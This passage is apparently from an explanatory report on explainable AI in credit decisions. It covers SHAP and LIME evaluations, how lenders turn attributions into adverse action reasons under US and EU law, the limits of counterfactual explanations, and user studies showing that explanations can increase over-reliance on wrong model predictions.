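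In the fairness part of the study, too, describing a model didn't necessarily improve the outcome. In a workshop paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that dropping the features vendors identified as driving racial disparities didn't make the models noticeably fairer and made them much less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models did better.

### What the study leaves open

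A tool can beat random features without finding the four most important ones, and the study doesn't show whether any tool found those four. For the logistic regression, the researchers could have checked this more strictly by computing the top four directly from the model's weights and comparing them with each tool's list.

The credit bureau made the researchers hide the names of some features, so the vendors couldn't use their knowledge of lending to spot implausible drivers, and nobody could test whether the drivers would make sense to an applicant. The researchers also put less work into the models than a lender normally would.

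The study tested only explanations made after training, so it offers only weak evidence that a lender may not need a black-box model. One vendor used only 20 features to make its model more readable. All six vendor-built models had an AUC of at least 0.844, so the readable one came within 0.027 of the best. The study doesn't report the readable model's exact AUC or whether a person could follow it.

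A buyer also can't use the results to pick a vendor. The researchers hid the vendors' identities and changed the code names between sections so readers couldn't track one company's results. Some tasks went beyond what the companies were selling at the time, so even a named result might not have described the product on sale.

There seems to be no later public test of these vendors' tools. FinRegLab's December 2023 policy analysis builds on the same results, and its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compares underwriting models and data sources. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tests three commercial language models on LendingClub data. It measures how well their feature rankings match those from an established explanation method, so a language model could score well by repeating that method's mistakes.

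The vendors may have changed their tools since 2023, but there is little public evidence on whether any changes helped. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain how machine-learning models make decisions. The study comparing vendors' tools supports a narrower claim, that raw SHAP ranking found better drivers than LIME for two complex credit models. A lender considering any vendor can run both of the study's tests on its own model. The tests require only the tool's list of drivers, a set of past applicants and the ability to rerun the model.

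## Turning an explanation into reasons for the person affected

A list of SHAP values means little to an applicant who has been refused credit. The lender has to make several choices to turn it into a letter she can use, and the law limits some of them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. Lenders call the letter an adverse action notice. They write the reasons in stock phrases called reason codes, each linked to one or more features.

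### From attributions to a letter

The lender needs a group to compare the applicant with. For credit scoring systems, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, allows the lender to find the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for passing. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

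The choice of comparison group can change the reasons given in the letter. The toy scorecard gives 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for high card use, and more points mean more risk. Half of all applicants have a missed payment and half have high card use, so the averages are 1.5 points for missed payments and 1 for card use. The refused applicant, who has both, is 1.5 points worse than average on missed payments and 1 point worse on card use. But the people who only just pass all have high card use and no missed payment. Compared with them, she is 3 points worse on missed payments and no worse on card use, so the letter would not list card use as a reason.

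For a scorecard, these differences are exactly the Shapley values of the points total when the same group is the baseline. SHAP therefore naturally extends the CFPB's methods to models that don't give each feature its own points, although the commentary doesn't mention SHAP. People who only just passed are usually the better comparison, because a rejected applicant wants to know why the lender accepted them and not her.

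The lender then ranks the features that raised her risk and leaves out those that lowered it. The reasons must come from factors that the system scored. The toy formula ignores credit history, so "short credit history" would be an inaccurate reason even though conditional Shapley values assign it 2.33 points. The lender also can't replace an odd reason with a more sensible one. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the CFPB requires the lender to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

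Next, the lender adds up the values of related features, so that several records of late payments become one reason. But values within a group can cancel out. Suppose a recent late payment counts 9 points against an applicant, a long record of paying on time takes off 6, and high card use counts 5 against her. "Payment history" then totals 3 and ranks below card use, although the late payment is the biggest single mark against her. It is safer to group features only if they all count against her and one specific phrase describes them all accurately.

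Each group then needs a phrase that the lender can give the applicant as a reason. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough. However, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". By that standard, "card use" would be acceptable. But an applicant who rarely uses her cards might wrongly conclude that she should use them more, so "high card use" is better.

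Finally, the lender adds any rule it applies outside the model. Suppose the toy lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt. The model never receives this fact, so a tool that examines only the model can't find the rule, but the lender has to disclose it. If a loan officer also reviews applications, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score is in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore has to record which stage decided each case.

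Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit bureau's score to tell the applicant up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB warns that this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal, since it explains only the bureau's score.

### What four reasons leave out

Regulation B does not set a number of reasons for a refusal, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. With a large model, four true reasons can account for only a small part of a refusal. Suppose a model with 652 features has a refusal threshold of 10 and gives an applicant a score of 30, while people who only just pass score 9. Her four largest drivers account for 3, 2, 2 and 1 points of the 21-point difference, and the other 648 features account for the remaining 13. A letter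 listing those four drivers would explain 8 of the 21 points. If the model adds up its features' contributions, fixing all four problems would still leave her at 22, far above the threshold.

This may partly explain why, in the vendor study, improving the four drivers that raw SHAP named got only 13 per cent of applicants accepted by the complex models. Grouping helps if many of the small contributions describe the same thing, such as late payments, but not if they come from hundreds of unrelated details.

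The letter also leaves out how far the applicant was from being accepted. Someone one point above the threshold and someone 40 points above it can receive identical reasons, although the first may need only a small improvement. The toy applicant's letter could list "recent missed payment" and "high card use" without showing that 8 of her 23 points come from having both. It also omits her strengths, so she can't tell which parts of her record to protect.

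### Why an attribution is not advice

Subtracting a feature's Shapley value from the score doesn't show what would happen if the applicant fixed that problem. With a clean file as the baseline, the toy applicant's values are 10 for the missed payment and 8 for card use:

| Change to her file | Score suggested by the attributions | Score from the model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the missed payment | 13 | 9 | accept |
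| Lower card use | 15 | 11 | refuse |
| Do both | 5 | 5 | accept |

Clearing the missed payment would be enough, although the attributions suggest that she has to fix both problems. Each Shapley value includes only half of the 8 points that the two facts add only in combination, so it understates the effect of removing either fact, which takes away all 8.

Choosing a different baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is an applicant who only just passes, the missed payment gets 14, which matches the effect of clearing it. But card use gets 0, which could lead the person to think that lowering it would achieve nothing.

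### How programs find counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation comes from running the model on changed inputs. With three yes/no facts, a program can try all seven other combinations, keep those the lender would accept and pick the one that changes the fewest facts. For the refused applicant, the explanation is that the lender would have accepted the application without the missed payment.

Real files have far too many combinations for this, so programs search for an accepted file close to the applicant's. The method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 minimises

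λ × (score − target score)² + distance from the applicant's file

The distance is the sum of the sizes of the feature changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. This puts pounds and percentages on a common scale. λ sets the weight given to reaching the target score, and the program raises it until the score is close enough.

Take another lender that refuses anyone who scores above 10 and uses this formula:

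score = 8 + 10 × (share of card limit used) − (income in units of £10,000)

An applicant who uses 90 per cent of her limit and earns £30,000 scores 8 + 9 − 3 = 14. She could reach 10 by cutting her card use to 50 per cent or by earning £70,000. If card use typically varies by 20 percentage points and income by £10,000, the distances are 2 for card use and 4 for income, so the program suggests lower card use. If card use typically varied by only 5 points, the distance for card use would be 8, and the program would suggest earning more. She would have no way of knowing that this setting determined the suggestion.

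The search can also stop just short of an acceptance. With λ = 1 and a target of 10, the best solution uses 52.5 per cent of the limit and gives a score of 10.25. Raising λ to 10 lowers the score to 10.025, which is still a refusal. A lender should therefore aim slightly below the threshold and run the model on the suggested file before sending the explanation.

### What counterfactuals can't promise

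Different changes can lead to the same decision. If the toy lender's threshold were 15, either clearing the missed payment or lowering card use would be enough. The lender could truthfully cite either change, so it could pick whichever reflected better on it. With ten yes/no features there are 1,023 ways to alter a file, and many of them might lead to acceptance. In the vendor study, the changes that two vendors suggested to get the same person approved usually had nothing in common.

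The applicant can't make some of these changes. She can't undo a missed payment, and if the program keeps that fact fixed, it finds no version of her file that would be accepted, because the lowest score she can reach is 11. The lender should tell her this, since she might otherwise pay down her card and expect to get the loan. Waiting would help, because the model counts only recent missed payments. If "recent" means the last 12 months, the letter could give the date when hers will stop counting. That wouldn't guarantee her a loan, as the lender may have changed its model or threshold by then.

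A change can also lower the score without lowering the risk of default. Suppose a borrower owes £900 on a card with a £1,000 limit and opens a second card with the same limit. Her card use falls from 90 to 45 per cent of her total limit, but she still owes £900. If the toy lender counts anything above half the limit as high, the refused applicant could lower her score from 23 to 11 this way. If many borrowers did the same, low card use would predict repayment less well, and the lender would have to refit its model. A counterfactual contains no evidence about what causes default, which the lender needs to advise people on how to become safer borrowers.

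A counterfactual can be very useful for contesting an error, though. If the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else, the statement that she would have been accepted without it shows that correcting that entry alone would reverse the refusal.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The CFPB has recently withdrawn guidance on these notices and amended the regulation behind them. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, including Circular 2022-03, on refusals that rely on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample notice forms. Lenders can no longer rely on these circulars as current guidance, but withdrawing them didn't repeal the regulation they interpret. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

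The CFPB issued the amendment in April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes. The rule ended liability under Regulation B for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

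None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which summarises the amendment, still lists notices of refusal among the regulation's topics, though the CFPB had not yet posted the full updated regulation when it wrote this summary. The CFPB's commentary also attributes the duty to the ECOA itself, an Act of Congress that an agency can't repeal by amending a regulation. A further rule in May 2026 dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, but that rule concerns reporting and doesn't change what lenders must tell applicants.

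A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the notice offers to give reasons on request instead of stating them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to provide them, according to the regulation's text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

Regulation B still prohibits lenders from deliberately using a neutral feature as a stand-in for a protected characteristic (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). An attribution can show that a model relies on such a feature, but not why the lender included it.

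### The European court's ruling on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

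According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation must also enable them to challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the court doesn't require it in every case.

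*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary from CDBF, reports that an Austrian court had wanted to order the disclosure of information including the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after. CDBF instead supports explaining how different data would have affected the result.

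A company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Austrian court still had to apply the ruling to the customer's case.

The duty also applies to companies that sell scores. As CDBF notes, the Court of Justice had already held in its Schufa ruling that a credit scoring company can itself make an automated decision. A lender that buys such a score may therefore need the seller's help to give the applicant a full explanation.

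### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points out that the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

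As the AI Act is written, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. This delay doesn't cover Article 86, because it applies only to Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*).

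It is less clear whether a refused applicant can already use the right. The rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) also exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before the Chapter III date unless the design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this exemption could keep a private lender's existing model outside Article 86 even after 2027. Until a court or regulator settles these points, an applicant refused by an automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

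### Which explanations would meet these standards

Signed SHAP values can supply the reasons that Regulation B requires if the lender uses a suitable comparison group and attributes the decision only to features that the model uses. LIME is riskier for a complex model. In the vendor study, it did little better than chance at identifying the features that drove predictions, so a lender would struggle to show that its reasons were accurate. A table of either method's numbers would probably not satisfy the European court on its own, because it doesn't explain in plain terms how the lender used the applicant's data.

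A lender can read its reasons directly from a sparse model. Under the one-feature rule, "recent missed payment" is the complete reason for the refusal and also shows what would have changed the decision. A bare formula still might not satisfy the European court. A short scorecard with the applicant's own points filled in and a sentence about the threshold would have a much better chance of doing so.

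Components from a sparse autoencoder are harder for an applicant to use. If a component were labelled "financial strain", the lender would still have to trace it to entries in her file before she could understand or dispute it.

Facts displayed from a knowledge graph are reasons for a decision only if the system used them to reach it. If a lender's program refused an applicant by following a path from her to a missed payment, that path gives the actual reason. Fujitsu's system looked up shared directors after Deep Tensor had rated a company, so they would not count as factors actually considered. A lender that uses a language model has to check that the facts cited in the model's answer affected the recommendation before repeating them as reasons.

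Counterfactuals match the European court's suggestion most closely, but a single one might not satisfy Regulation B. With a threshold of 15, a lender could truthfully tell the toy applicant that lower card use would have been enough. But if it didn't also mention her missed payment, which raised her score more, it would omit a principal reason.

Article 86 also requires the lender to explain what part the model played in its decision-making procedure. No explanation tool can determine from the model alone whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it, so the lender has to get that information from its own records.

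## Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation that passes every test of faithfulness can still be useless to a loan officer, who may misread it, ignore it or take it as a reason to trust a wrong score. Checking whether it helps requires watching people use it, which researchers rarely do. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites a paper whose title says that under 1 per cent of explainable-AI papers validate their explanations with humans.

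### What to measure

Testers can check whether people understand the model by asking them to predict its output for a new case. They can also ask people to spot the model's mistakes, or to make the real decision with and without the explanation.

Asking people how much they trust an explanation doesn't replace any of these tests. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals as ways to explain predictions about business processes. In the group with high perceived accuracy of the system, people who received counterfactuals did worst on the task, yet they reported more confidence than people who received feature importance (3.97 versus 3.61). They also agreed with the system most, although two of its predictions were wrong. The counterfactuals probably didn't cause the low scores, because the average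 was already 1.70 before people saw them and rose to 1.85 afterwards.

Accuracy can mislead too. Suppose a model predicts whether 100 past borrowers defaulted and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer sees each prediction and gives her own answer:

| | Right predictions she accepts | Wrong predictions she accepts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% |
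| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78% |

The explanations seem to help, but with them she catches only 2 of the model's errors instead of 10. She would be even more accurate, at 80 per cent, if she accepted every prediction. If the model were right only half the time and her rates of accepting correct and incorrect predictions stayed the same, the explanations would lower her accuracy from 62.5 to 52.5 per cent.

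Researchers call the acceptance of wrong predictions over-reliance. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where a persuasive explanation leads people to trust a system more than they should, even when its advice is wrong.

A test of whether explanations improve decisions has to include wrong predictions and report the results for those separately. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have made them more accurate.

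The test also needs a condition in which people see the prediction without the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the heatmap's additional 0.8 points were not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would have credited the whole gain to the heatmap.

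Comparing real explanations with fake ones is also useful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors chose insulin doses with a model's help. In ten cases, without telling the doctors, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that features no longer matched their contributions. If doctors decide equally well with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

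### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Rudin argues that people can detect a model's problems more easily when they can see what it uses. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same eight features of each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Since the predictions were identical, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

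In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group worked without a model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They also said they were more confident in the model than people who had the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it any more closely. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were.

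The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by about $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, when there was no warning, people who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than those who didn't. When the screen pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment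 itself, which may also explain the result of the third experiment. The eight-feature formula, which gave people the most to read, also produced the worst results in the first two experiments, although the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data.

The participants in these experiments were laypeople using one simple model, and they had to notice an error in a single case. The experiments didn't test the situation in Rudin's best examples, where analysts study a model for a long time and then correct the data behind it. The results are more relevant to a loan officer who handles one file at a time. She may add up a scorecard's points perfectly and still overlook something odd about the applicant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two easy precautions, flagging unusual cases and having people record their own estimate before they see the model's, but say both still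 need testing.

### Doctors who saw a biased model's heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in which the explanations pointed to the model's flaw. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest x-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They worked on two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw heatmaps explaining the models' predictions.

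One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

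| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy alone (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models mostly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than when working alone, so the heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard. The apparent benefit of heatmaps with the standard model is also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap heavily.

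A better heatmap might not have solved this, since these already marked the wrong part of the body. A clinician also has to know what the colours mean and treat a highlighted bone as a warning about the model. The participants took part online and were younger than average, and The Hospitalist notes that other kinds of clinician might understand the explanations better.

### Data scientists who over-read the charts

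People who build models for a living can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had charts from either SHAP or an additive model.

The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems built into the task, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

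In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but they found the explanations no less reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy, while only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and rated the model as less ready to deploy.

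The survey also directly compared a readable model with attribution. People who used the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly and found the work less demanding than people who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. This is reasonable evidence that additive models are easier to read, although the two groups saw different models (of nearly equal accuracy). The survey didn't measure whether either group made better decisions. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes the additive-model software they tested.

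### Explanations that let people check the answer

Explanations have improved people's decisions in some experiments. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help when a person can use them to check whether the model's answer is right. Their goal is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

A maze example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model picks the right exit for 80 of 100 mazes, and a person working alone finds it for 70. If she can't check the model's answers, she can accept them all and get 80 right. If the model also highlights a route, she can trace it to see whether it runs through a wall. If she catches all 20 errors and solves 14 of those mazes herself, her usual rate, she gets 94 right, more than she or the model would alone. Explanations are well suited to puzzles like these, which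 are slow to solve but quick to check.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and model together did better than either alone. These tasks were mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In 21 others, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and the person and model together did not outperform the better of the two. Most of these used feature importance, for tasks such as lending, rearrest and income prediction. In the remaining three, the person and model together did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanation.

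The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and knowing the results could have influenced their decisions. The tasks also differ in many other ways. An experiment that varies how easy checking is within a single task gives better evidence.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones. The effect was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

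Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many won't read it. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, forcing people to think, for example by making them wait for the explanation, led them to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

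Time is a simple measure of the effort it takes to use an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating the age of a fetus from scans took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds after the researchers added them, not a significant difference. But such a small increase may also mean that people barely looked at the explanations.

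*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a somewhat different account, in which an explanation helps if it supplies relevant information that people lack. It reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out by reading it.

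The result on deceptive text is compatible with Fok and Weld, who list two studies of deceptive reviews among the failures, because they use a stricter test. They require people and model together to beat the model alone, while in the reanalysis people only had to do better with an explanation than without one. The reanalysis also suggests that developers could run a pilot without explanations, find out what people miss and choose explanations that provide it.

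A loan officer can't check a prediction of default when she decides on the loan, because the borrower hasn't yet had time to repay or default. She still can't check it with Shapley values, but she can use them to find an entry she can check, such as a missed payment that may belong to someone else.

For some questions, a knowledge graph could let people check the answer itself. If an employee asks how many days of leave the company allows and the system shows the relevant regulation, she can check the answer against it. This works whether or not the language model used that regulation, which is why Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions. A path from a drug to a disease doesn't let people verify the answer in the same way.

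Neither Kaur and colleagues' comparison nor any of the 29 in Fok and Weld's table included graph paths. The clinicians who judged TxGNN's drug predictions did use graph paths, but that study compared them only with no explanation. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to give three groups the same predictions, some of them wrong, with either attributions, a readable model or graph paths, and count how many of the wrong predictions each group caught.
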